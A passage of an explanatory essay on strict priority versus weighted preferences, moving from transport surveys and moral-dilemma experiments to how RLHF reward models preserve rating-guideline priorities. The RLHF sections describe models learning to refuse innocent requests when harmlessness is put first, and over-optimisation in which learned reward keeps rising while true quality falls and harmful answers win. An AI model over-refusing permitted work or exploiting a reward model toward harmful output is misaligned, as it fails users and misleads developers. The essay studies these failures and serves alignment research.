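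The criticism of the standard model is convincing, but the lower percentages are also inexact because they depend on the assumed distribution of weights. Hess and colleagues used the lognormal, which allows weights very close to zero, so their model may count some people who really did ignore an attribute as giving it a tiny weight. On the other hand, adding a class with zero weight to the model with continuous weights improved its fit in every data set. It is much harder to believe that 16% of rail commuters don't care about fares than that most don't care about wifi, and Hess and colleagues suspect that ignoring cost is a product of the survey.

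In *When Zeros Count*, Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2022) used ten applications to compare models that allow for varied tastes, non-attendance or both. They found non-attendance in various settings, and models that neglected it often predicted less well and gave biased estimates. Analysts therefore have reason to allow for both varied tastes and non-attendance.

The choice of model can greatly affect estimates of willingness to pay. For the rail and bus commuters, Hess and colleagues estimated that saving an hour of travel time was worth £2.16 in a simple logit model, £0.46 in the standard latent-class model, £3.73 with two free weights and £6.09 with a range of weights or zero. The £0.46 figure averages £0.99 for people who consider both time and fare with zero for the 53% who supposedly ignore time. It leaves out people who supposedly ignore fares, because they would count as willing to pay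 any amount.

### Should analysts delete these respondents?

Some analysts drop people whose answers follow a single attribute. Killi and colleagues object that this wastes data and can bias the estimates if these people simply have strong preferences. They cite a 2006 article by Lancsar and Louviere on whether deleting "irrational" responses means investigating preferences or imposing them.

Whether it helps to delete respondents who always follow one attribute depends on why they answered as they did. Suppose that 40 of 100 drivers would pay €4 to save an hour and another 40 would pay €8. The other 20 always take the faster trip in a survey where the most expensive time saving costs €9.20 an hour. If the analyst deletes those 20, the average value of an hour saved is €6.

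- If the 20 would really pay €20, the true average is €8.80, so deleting them makes the estimate almost a third too low.
- If they were taking a shortcut and would really pay €5, the true average is €5.80, so deleting them does little harm. Keeping them and taking their choices at face value would give an average of at least €6.64.
- If they put time strictly first, there is no true average.

Deletion can also remove some kinds of people more than others. In the Norwegian surveys, it would disproportionately remove richer car commuters who always took the faster trip, which would probably lower the estimated value of time. Among public transport users in Oslo, it would disproportionately remove poorer people who always took the cheaper trip. This would probably raise the estimated willingness to pay for better services, partly because the sample would include fewer of the people who could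 least afford them.

Alemu and colleagues suggest treating people according to their reasons for ignoring an attribute. An analyst would keep a zero weight on the attribute for people who are truly indifferent to it, and count the answers of people who ignored it to simplify the choice less heavily. This seems better than a single rule for everyone, but it relies on people knowing and reporting their reasons.

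An analyst can also report the median, which does not require a figure for every driver. In the example, the median is €8 an hour whether the last 20 drivers would pay €20 or would refuse to give up time at any price. It falls to €5 if they were taking a shortcut in answering the survey, so the analyst still has to rule out that possibility. But the Kaldor–Hicks test requires a total, not a median, and that total doesn't exist if even one of those drivers would need infinite compensation.

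## Do people apply moral rules strictly or weigh them?

Probably no one would need infinite compensation for a slower journey, but many people say that some acts are wrong whatever the benefit. Someone with a strict rule against killing bystanders judges it wrong whether it would save five people or five million, and no amount of money changes that. Someone who weighs the bystander's life against other lives may nearly always agree, but would accept the killing if it saved enough people.

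Many experiments on moral judgment offer only two extreme options. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can push a bystander onto the tracks to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers. Refusing to push fits a strict rule, but it also fits weighing if the person counts a death she causes as worse than five deaths she fails to prevent. If the experimenter raises the number of workers to 100 and the person still refuses, she may count a death she causes as worse than 100 deaths she fails to prevent.

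Even if people switch from rejecting harm to accepting it when more lives are at stake, they may not be weighing the harm against the lives. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In this theory, an emotional reaction produces an absolute ban on harm, deliberate reasoning favours saving the most lives, and the verdict depends on which process prevails. If reasoning prevails more often when more lives are at stake, people will switch without weighing the ban against the lives. With only two options, people who do weigh the two would appear to switch in the same way.

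### Dilemmas that allow a compromise

Guzmán and colleagues therefore used a dilemma with options between the extremes. Country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can fight on with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers, or bomb civilians, which makes B surrender sooner. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die if A doesn't bomb, and almost no soldiers die if A kills 4 million civilians. Participants could also choose an option in between, such as 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers dead.

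The 1,745 participants, all American adults, answered 21 scenarios in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen scenarios had intermediate options and six had only the extremes. Everyone answered the set twice. In one version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

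Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise in at least one of the two versions. Of those who compromised, 85% did so three or more times, and compromisers took an intermediate option in 58% of the scenarios that had one, so accidental choices do not explain the result. Someone who put either sparing civilians or the total number of survivors strictly first would never choose an intermediate option.

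But a weigher with a fixed exchange rate wouldn't compromise either. If she counts one civilian as three soldiers, she spares every civilian when each civilian death would save fewer than three soldiers, and kills them all when each would save more. She compromises only if the exchange rate changes as more people die, for example because each further death in a group matters more when fewer of its members are left. People who never compromised may therefore be weighers too. Someone who counts a civilian as eight soldiers would spare every civilian in all 21 scenarios, because killing a civilian never saves more than seven soldiers. Likewise, a driver may always take the faster trip only because the survey offers too small a saving on the slower one.

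Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers were consistent with a single ranking of outcomes. They used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which extends the idea behind WARP to chains of choices. Suppose Nora answers two of the scenarios, where (1, 4) means that 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers survive.

- From (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 6), she chooses (0, 6).
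- From (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 7), she chooses (1, 3).

If she thinks it better for more people to survive, her two choices contradict each other. The first puts (0, 6) above (1, 4), and so above (1, 3), where fewer soldiers survive. The second puts (1, 3) above (0, 7), and so above (0, 6). A person can commit up to 152 such violations over 21 scenarios. The table gives results for the version in which nobody was willing to take part in the war.

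| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a random participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

Most compromisers were therefore following some stable pattern. Guzmán and colleagues also argue that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that pass this test, but at least two can. One is to always spare half the civilians and half the soldiers, which passes as long as every menu has that option. Another is to spare the first million civilians no matter how many soldiers die, and then save as many soldiers as possible. This second rule is a strict priority with a cap, like the simulated doctors' rule for white blood cells.

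The average answers fit neither rule. The share of soldiers that participants wanted to save rose with the number of soldiers saved per civilian death. Under the first rule it would stay at half, and under the second it would fall if the number of soldiers at risk stayed the same. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the averages that, with its parameters rounded, gives each outcome the score

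√(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

The weight α on civilians was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. With a weight of 0.61, the best choice saves about 56% of the soldiers when each civilian death saves two of them, and about 82% when it saves seven. The averages include people who always spared the civilians and people who never did, so it may be that no individual follows this formula.

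There is good evidence that people weigh lives against other lives, at least in an imagined war. This doesn't show that the same people would weigh one bystander's life against money. Even within the experiment, 78% of participants changed some answers between the two versions of the story, so weights inferred from one situation may not apply in another.

### Values that people call absolute

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term "protected values" in 1997 for values that people refuse to trade off, especially against money. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so people object to taking part in an exchange as well as to its results. Quantity therefore matters less, and a person may think it as wrong to destroy a small forest as a large one.

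A rule against destroying forests is different from giving forest area strict priority. Someone who puts area first would always save the larger forest, while someone who follows the rule may see no difference between destroying a large forest and a small one. An analyst who uses hectares as the attribute could mistake the second person's answers for carelessness. The relevant attribute may be a yes/no one: whether she takes part in the destruction at all.

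Philip Tetlock and his colleagues study similar refusals. *A Taboo Trade Off model for Discrete Choice Analysis* summarizes this work and defines *taboo* trade-offs as those that people find morally problematic. A standard example, used in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025), is a trade between human lives, a "sacred" value, and money, a "secular" one. The war dilemma involves only lives, so people who compromised there might still refuse to put a price on a life.

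People who call a value absolute often make exceptions when the details change. Baron and Leshner found in 2000 that people who professed protected values would often accept harm to those values if it was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit. Similarly, most of the Scots described in the last section who said that wildlife had a right to protection at any cost offered a limited sum to save a wood.

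Someone who refuses large harms but accepts small ones is not necessarily weighing harm against benefit. They may be following a lexicographic semiorder, for example by ignoring any risk below one in a million and refusing every larger one. A better test is to keep the harm the same and raise the benefit. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-thousand risk of a death for £1 million but accepts it for £1 billion is weighing the two.

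Economists can allow for reluctance without assuming a strict rule. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and concluded that standard choice models leave out the moral costs and benefits of a decision. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018) had already proposed a remedy in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, which adds penalties for taboo trade-offs to the logit model. In a simple version, a city councillor judges a cut to the road safety budget by

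utility of the cut = 0.5 × (£ millions saved) − 2 × (extra deaths) − 3 if the trade-off is taboo

She would accept one extra death for anything over £4 million without the penalty, but needs more than £10 million with it. For ten deaths she needs more than £46 million, or £4.6 million each, because the penalty applies only once. A survey that offered at most £8 million for one death would make her look like someone who would refuse any amount of money.

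The analyst also has to decide what triggers the penalty. If any risk of death triggers it, however small, the councillor would demand over £6 million to accept a one-in-a-million chance of a single death. People who drive to work accept small risks for much less, although they may not see this as trading lives for money. If the penalty instead shrinks with the risk, it is harder to distinguish from a large weight on lives.

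A large enough benefit can outweigh a finite penalty for taboo trade-offs, just as it can outweigh Swait's penalty for exceeding a cutoff. If a model with such a penalty fits people's choices well, that is evidence that they are reluctant to make these trade-offs, but not that they refuse to.

### Who gets the life jacket?

People who choose between lives may also follow a priority order such as "women and children first". In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues looked for such orders in a new data set. Their 673 participants imagined a plane about to crash with one life jacket left, and ranked the passengers by who should get it. Passengers differed in age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of surviving without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance. Each participant ranked the passengers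 within 17 groups of two to four, which gives 30 pairwise comparisons per person and 20,190 in all.

The researchers searched all possible priority orders for the one that best fitted each person, and on average it matched 79.8% of that person's comparisons. They take this as a sign that people may have lexicographic preferences, because it is far better than guessing. But guessing is too easy a standard when the search can choose from 645,120 orders (seven attributes, each with two possible directions). Even if someone answered by tossing a coin, the best single attribute, in its better direction, would match about 20 of the 30 comparisons, and a full order could do better.

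Predicting new answers is a fairer test. Mohsin and colleagues fitted several models to part of each person's data and tested them on the rest. They used a randomized version of the greedy method for the priority orders.

| Model, fitted to each person | Correct on fitted comparisons | Correct on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 78% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 64% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
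| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

The priority orders predicted almost as well as the neural networks and are much easier to understand, but no model predicted well. With so few comparisons per person, the neural networks had little chance to learn anything a simpler model would miss, so their similar performance is weak evidence about how people decided.

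Participants also rated the importance of each attribute from 0 to 10. Priority orders built from these ratings matched only 65.2% of participants' comparisons, even though the researchers chose the best-fitting direction for each attribute. The average correlation between the rated order and the best-fitting one was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that choices are a better guide to priorities than ratings. But some of the mismatch probably comes from errors in the fitted orders, since each was the best of many candidates.

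The Moral Machine, an online experiment about which people a self-driving car should spare, has the opposite limitation. According to Mohsin and colleagues, it collected about 40 million comparisons but only about 14 per person, which is plenty for modeling the whole population but very little for inferring any one person's priority order. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths reported in 2020 that adding rule-like moral principles to a weighted model of these choices improved it. But a principle added as another term in a weighted sum can still be outweighed by the other terms, so the improvement is not evidence that anyone applies the principle strictly.

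### Who gets the kidney?

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed an attribute before using it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

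One participant described a lexicographic semiorder almost exactly, comparing patients first on years of life gained and considering dependents only if the patients were close on years. Another put waiting time first but would let a patient with one year to live go ahead of someone who had waited ten years. Four participants gave patients points for their advantages, which is tallying or a weighted sum.

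Thresholds are easy to mistake for strict priorities. Someone who treats two dependents the same as one may still weigh having dependents against years of life. A semiorder requires a threshold on the difference between patients and a fixed order of attributes. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five decision strategies, many chose "assign weights and add" as the closest to their own. But these participants could say only which attributes mattered more, not their exact weights. A priority order needs only that ranking, so we can't tell from their descriptions which rule they used.

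Some participants relied on a single attribute only when weighing several did not settle the choice. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent and a patient who would live longer, called the choice really difficult and went with years of life "in a spot of indecisiveness". Another counted points and used the most important attribute to break a tie. Their hardest choices would look like strict priority to an analyst, even though they had tried weighing the attributes first.

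*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an experiment with the same structure as Nora's eight flats. Patients were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Each of 289 people compared all 28 pairs of profiles. As a group, they put age ahead of drinking, but they could still favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and was in remission. Two DeepSeek language models in the same study always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes.

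Dickerson and colleagues describe human preferences as more nuanced than the models' near-lexicographic ones. This may be true, but group results cannot prove it. Suppose 40% of people put age strictly first, 30% put drinking first and 30% put health first. Then 60% would choose an older patient who is healthy and drinks little over a younger one who is unhealthy and drinks more, even though none of them makes trade-offs. The researchers would need to check how often each person's 28 answers fit a single priority order.

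### Learning how people edit attributes

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model around the thresholds that people described. It first transforms each attribute with a learned "editing rule", then adds up the results:

P(x over y) = σ( sum of hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ) over all attributes i )

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for attribute i, and σ turns the total difference into a probability, as the logistic function does in the Bradley–Terry model. If hᵢ is a straight line for every attribute, the model is a weighted sum. If the rule for dependents jumps between zero and one dependent and is flat afterwards, the person cares only whether there are any dependents. A more general version lets the editing rule for one attribute depend on the value of another.

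The researchers took each person's choices about who should get a kidney from two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, fitted the model to 70% of them, and used it to predict the rest. They also simulated five people who used thresholds, tallying and similar rules.

| Model | 15 people, first study | 40 people, second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules, then adding | 90% | 90% | 89% |
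| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The editing rules predicted real people's choices barely better than logistic regression, but their advantage is that the analyst can read them. In one participant's fitted rules, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. These rules predicted 78% of the participant's test answers correctly, compared with 76% for logistic regression, which missed both patterns. Such a small difference is not strong evidence that the participant thought this way, so it would help to show people their fitted rules and ask whether they recognise them.

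The model is not neutral about strict priorities. Cousins and colleagues derive it from axioms, one of which, codomain span, requires that

for every option x and every probability p between 0 and 1, there is an option y with P(x over y) = p.

Someone who follows a priority order without errors always chooses x, never chooses x, or has no preference because the options are the same. No option y would make her choose x with a probability of 70%, so the axiom excludes her before the analyst has seen any data. It would also exclude Nora, who has a constant 10% error rate, because she chooses x with a probability of only 10%, 50% or 90%.

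A person who weighs attributes without error also fails the axiom. But someone who weighs them and hesitates over close choices can satisfy it if the attributes vary continuously, while someone with strict priorities and a constant error rate cannot. The fitted model can still imitate a priority order over attributes with a few levels, as a weighted sum can. The analyst would then see a steep editing rule and might conclude that the person would accept a trade-off, even though the axiom had already ruled out any other conclusion. Cousins and colleagues did not include a priority-order model in their comparison, so their results don't show whether one would have been as accurate.

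### When the same person answers differently

All these methods assume that a person's answers reflect something stable. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) showed people the same kidney choices at different times, and many changed some of their answers. Keswani and colleagues report that the changes were more common in choices people found difficult.

This matters because the difficult choices are often the ones that distinguish strict priorities from weighing. In the kidney experiment with eight profiles, as with Nora's flats, an age-first order and a weighted sum with weights in the same order can disagree on only one pair. Here, that pair is the young patient with both disadvantages against the old patient with neither. Suppose someone chooses the young patient in that pair 70% of the time and answers the other 27 pairs consistently. An analyst who asks once has a 70% chance of finding a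 perfect priority order and a 30% chance of finding someone who weighs the attributes. If the analyst asks again a week later, the two answers have a 42% chance of contradicting each other.

People who weigh attributes tend to change their answers on close choices, but someone who puts age strictly first should find these no harder than any other choice in which one patient is younger. The link between difficulty and changed answers therefore favours weighing. However, people who switch between priority orders, or who have not yet formed a view, would also be less consistent when attributes conflict.

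When people change their answers, the later ones may be better. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, four of whom changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant while explaining their reasons. One had said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then started to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. If an analyst treats this as random error and pools all the answers, the inferred priority order will mix the person's earlier and later views. If the change came from reflection, the later answers deserve more weight. The analyst can check by repeating the early questions at the end and asking anyone whose answer changed which one they stand by.

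## Do reward models preserve the priorities in rating guidelines?

Companies that train AI systems can tell their human or AI raters in writing which criterion comes first, instead of inferring the order from the raters' choices. But the system usually learns from a reward model's scores, so the order is preserved only if those scores follow it, both for the outputs that raters compared and for new ones.

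### What OpenAI told its raters

OpenAI described its instructions for InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow requests, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors supplied the ratings. They ranked between four and nine outputs for each request, and every pair in a ranking counted as one comparison. OpenAI fitted the reward model by minimising the average of

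−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z))

over all pairs in which a rater preferred output y to output z for request x. Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, so this is the Bradley–Terry model. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Raters had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but in the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". OpenAI explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests, which might have led it to refuse innocent ones too. It added that different applications need different levels of caution. Even a reward model that reproduced the training ratings perfectly would therefore have had the wrong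 order of priorities for the evaluation.

The evaluation instructions didn't set a strict priority either. They said that "for most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful". But they told raters to favour an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical advice.

This exception can produce circular preferences. Suppose a one-point difference in harmlessness is slight, a two-point difference is more than slight, and a three-point difference in helpfulness makes an output much more helpful. Output A scores 10 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, B scores 9 and 3, and C scores 8 and 6. The exception puts B above A and C above B, but C is two points less harmless than A, so A beats C. No reward model can reproduce all three preferences. A rater who has to rank the three outputs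 must go against the rule for at least one pair, and the reward model would learn that decision instead of the written rule.

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a "trustworthy-before-helpful" order for high-stakes requests, such as questions about self-harm. An answer must reach a threshold of harmlessness or honesty before its helpfulness counts. The language model rates its own answers against written definitions.

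### Do raters follow the order?

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken OpenAI's screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Neither figure measures whether raters followed the order of priorities in their instructions. Raters could ignore that order and agree because they like the same answers, or follow it and disagree about which answers are harmful.

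In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how to check raters' effort using golden questions, which are pairs whose right answer the company already knows. They conclude that golden questions should have very certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In an online experiment, these questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks.

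Golden questions could also test priorities. Suppose a rater puts harmlessness first but guesses on a fifth of the pairs. She will choose a clearly harmless answer over a clearly harmful one 90% of the time, however helpful the harmful one is. If she instead weighs harmlessness against helpfulness, she will choose the harmless answer less often as the harmful one becomes more helpful. To tell these two cases apart, a company would need golden questions with both small and large differences in helpfulness.

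AI raters often explain their choices, which makes it easier to see which criterion they mention. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI rater comparing two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The AI rater called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human rater also chose the first, but because the second contained inaccuracies. Under instructions that put truthfulness first, the AI rater's label would be right even though the rater missed the inaccuracies that should have decided it.

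Wang and colleagues found that AI raters often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained for rating. These are older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the critiques, including its own, by comparing them with human ones. A critique may also misstate what determined the choice. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat a correct label as evidence that a rater applied the right criterion.

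### When harmlessness rarely decides

Suppose all raters follow the same strict order of priorities, with harmlessness first. A neural network with enough capacity can represent the resulting ranking of any finite set of outputs, or any other ranking without cycles, because it can give those outputs any scores. Learning the ranking is harder because developers must estimate the scores from a limited number of noisy comparisons.

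Few of those comparisons may be informative. Raters labeled 6.9% of the requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model (about 2,300 of 33,207) as having sensitive content. Even for a sensitive request, all the outputs may be harmless, in which case raters decide on something else. And if the harmless output is also the more helpful one, which criterion comes first can't be inferred from the comparison.

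Suppose harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness in 2% of pairs. A reward model that chose at random on those pairs would get about half of them wrong, which would lower its overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 72% of comparisons by the raters who supplied their training data and about 70% of those by other raters, so a one-point loss would be easy to miss among their errors.

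A developer can measure accuracy separately on the conflicting pairs and collect more of them. Collecting more should help the network learn the order, but changing the mix of pairs also changes how much each attribute appears to be worth, as with Nora's flats.

### Agreement is not importance

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a share p of raters prefer one output to another, the preferred output's score is higher by the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The difference is 1.1 when 75% of raters agree and 2.9 when 95% agree.

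Suppose raters put safety first, but half of them overlook a dangerous dose in a medical answer. When two answers differ only in the dose, the raters who notice it choose the safe answer and the others guess, so the safe answer wins 75% of the time. When two answers differ only in spelling, the well-spelled one wins 95% of the time. A reward model that converts these win rates to points and adds them scores a well-spelled dangerous answer 1.8 points higher than a badly spelled safe one, and predicts that raters will choose the safe answer only 14% of the time. They would actually choose it about half the time, because those who notice the dose ignore the spelling.

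A neural network doesn't have to add the leads. If the training data contain enough conflicts between safety and spelling, it can learn how raters resolve them. Without enough of these conflicts, a small safety penalty may only mean that the danger was hard to see.

Some developers ask raters how much better the preferred output is. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), an earlier project, HelpSteer2-Preference, used such answers in its Bradley–Terry losses. These answers separate the size of an advantage from the number of raters who see it. But to convey a strict priority, raters would have to report a very large advantage whenever harmlessness decided the comparison, even if the difference in harmlessness was small.

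### A harmful answer that is helpful enough

Suppose that raters always chose a harmless answer over a harmful one, and that the two answers never differed by more than four units of helpfulness. A reward model that treats harmlessness as worth five units of helpfulness fits every comparison. But if later training produces a harmful answer six units more helpful than the harmless one, the model gives the harmful answer the higher score. As with Nora and the discounted flat, we can infer only a minimum value for the top attribute from the observed choices.

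The penalty for moving away from the starting model can limit the damage. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the starting model chooses between just these two answers and gives the harmful one once in 1,000 times. With β = 0.5, optimisation raises that to 0.7%. With β = 0.2 it becomes 13%, and with β = 0.1 it becomes 96%. The penalty keeps the harmful answer rare in the first case, but the score still favours it. Raheja and Pochhi describe the same pattern more generally: as a system moves further from its starting point, its learned reward keeps rising while its true quality peaks and then falls.

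Reward models built for similar purposes can also score unusual outputs differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as an answer. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. Raters usually judge longer answers, so many of these scores were probably extrapolations.

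Christian and colleagues also found that the models gave low scores to references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. If so, those models had learned to penalise any mention of a group rather than abuse of it. A system trained on such scores could put "harmlessness" first and still not follow the guidelines as intended.

### Pooling raters with different orders

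Combining raters' answers can reverse a majority's priority even if raters never make mistakes. Suppose a request has three possible answers. A refusal is harmless but unhelpful, a full answer is helpful but risky, and a partial answer is as risky as the full one but less helpful. Sixty percent of raters put harmlessness first and 40% put helpfulness first.

| Pair | Harmlessness first (60%) | Helpfulness first (40%) | Share choosing the first answer |
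|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or full answer | refusal | full | 60% |
| Refusal or partial answer | refusal | partial | 60% |
| Full or partial answer | full | full | 100% |

If the three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the full answer first and predicts that raters choose it over the refusal 58% of the time. They actually choose it only 40% of the time. The full answer scores higher because raters always choose it over the partial answer. If the developer had left out the partial answer, the refusal would rank first.

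This is an example of a known property. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitting this model ranks outputs by Borda count, which is each output's average win rate against the others. An output can therefore rank above a rival that a majority prefers to it, if it wins more comparisons overall.

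Stronger failures are possible when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that fitting such a score can put b above a even when every rater prefers a to b. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that polynomials of limited degree do not solve the problem. The features limit which rankings are possible. If length is the only feature, for instance, the score can rank the longest or the shortest answer first, but never one in between. Retraining the whole network can change the features, so these proofs apply more directly to simple scorers than to large reward models.

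Nasipuri and colleagues propose a method that penalises a linear score for each unanimous or majority preference it violates. On one real data set, the method produced only 16% fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry model.

Developers who instead try to separate the raters into types need more than pairwise comparisons, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when groups differ systematically, nobody can tell their preferences apart using such labels without additional structure. Raheja and Pochhi state that developers need rankings of three or more answers.

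Suppose one answer is only harmless, another only truthful and a third only helpful. If half the raters use the order harmless-truthful-helpful and half use the reverse, each answer wins half its comparisons. The same happens if half use truthful-harmless-helpful and half use the reverse. We could distinguish the two populations from rankings of all three answers, because the answer that always comes second is the truthful one in the first population and the harmless one in the other.

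Knowing the criteria also helps. Against a truthful and helpful but harmful answer, a harmless answer that is neither truthful nor helpful would win half the time in the first population and never in the second. If all raters follow strict orders over these three yes/no criteria without error, six pairs of answers are enough to work out how common each order is: three that set one criterion against another, and three that set one criterion against the other two. Those are strong assumptions, but a developer who writes the guidelines at least knows what the criteria are supposed to be.

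Asking the same rater twice also helps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous choices cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from noise or hidden ties. Suppose 70% of labels favour the safer of two answers. The table shows how often two labels would disagree under three explanations of this split.

| Explanation | Two different raters | Same rater, asked twice |
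|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose the safer answer, 30% never do | 42% | 0% |
| Every rater chooses the safer answer 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 40% choose the safer answer, 60% see a tie and toss a coin | 42% | 30% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two columns is half the variance in raters' lasting preferences, when each choice counts as 1 or −1. If raters can abstain, the developer can also see how many have no preference. In simulations, the gap and the number of abstentions together reliably separated cases where a developer should average out noise, allow for different raters or ask further questions. But lasting disagreement could come from different weights as well as different orders, so the developer would still need diagnostic pairs to tell which.

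AI raters may not have a single order either. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to seven language models' own answers to Moral Machine dilemmas. They estimated an effective number of rankings between 1.0 and 4.9 for the models, compared with about 2.6 for human answers. A single AI rater can therefore behave like a group of people who disagree. However, these rankings are of the characters in the dilemmas, so they do not show whether the models or people compared the characters' attributes in a strict order.

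Even after a developer has found different types of rater, it is unclear how to combine their preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single system should maximise the average reward across types, which requires information about the raters. But someone with a strict priority has no natural scale on which to average her preferences with other people's. *The Sign Estimator* shows that the standard method can give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones, so raters who refuse to trade could have too little influence when others are nearly indifferent.

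### Keeping the criteria apart

Developers can collect judgments on each criterion instead of only an overall preference. InstructGPT's raters recorded whether an output made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested whether adding separate signals to the text improves predictions of human preferences in a public data set from Anthropic. Ten language models that read only the text scored below 0.74 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation of preferred and rejected answers is 1. Adding the answer's length, toxicity, relevance and whether it was a refusal raised the best score to 0.84. But their formula adds everything into one score, so a large enough advantage elsewhere can make up for toxicity.

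Another approach is to fit a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then look for the most helpful behaviour that keeps harm below a limit. If the limit applies to average harm, many safe answers can offset a rare dangerous one. If it applies to each answer, the method screens out answers that exceed the limit, then weighs the rest by helpfulness.

Errors in the cost model matter more as the search widens. Suppose 1% of all answers are harmful, and the cost model misses 5% of the harmful answers but never rejects a safe one. Then about one in 2,000 of the answers that pass is harmful. But if half of the most helpful answers are harmful, about one in 20 of the most helpful answers that pass will be harmful.

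Developers can also use written rules, which an AI rater checks by answering yes or no. They can then protect the order by limiting how much helpfulness counts, for example with

score = 6 × (1 if harmless, 0 if not) + helpfulness, rescaled to lie between 0 and 5

This score meets Jedidi and Kohli's condition for a weighted sum to reproduce a priority order, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm. But this depends on the AI rater judging harmlessness as yes or no. If the rater instead reports the probability that an answer is harmless, the difference between 90% and 100% changes the score by only 0.6, and helpfulness can outweigh it.

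The score ranks every harmless answer above every harmful one, but even with perfect yes/no judgments, training for the highest average score can favor a system that accepts a small risk of harm in exchange for more helpfulness. A system that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time loses 0.06 on average, so it scores higher overall if taking that risk raises its average helpfulness by more than 0.06.

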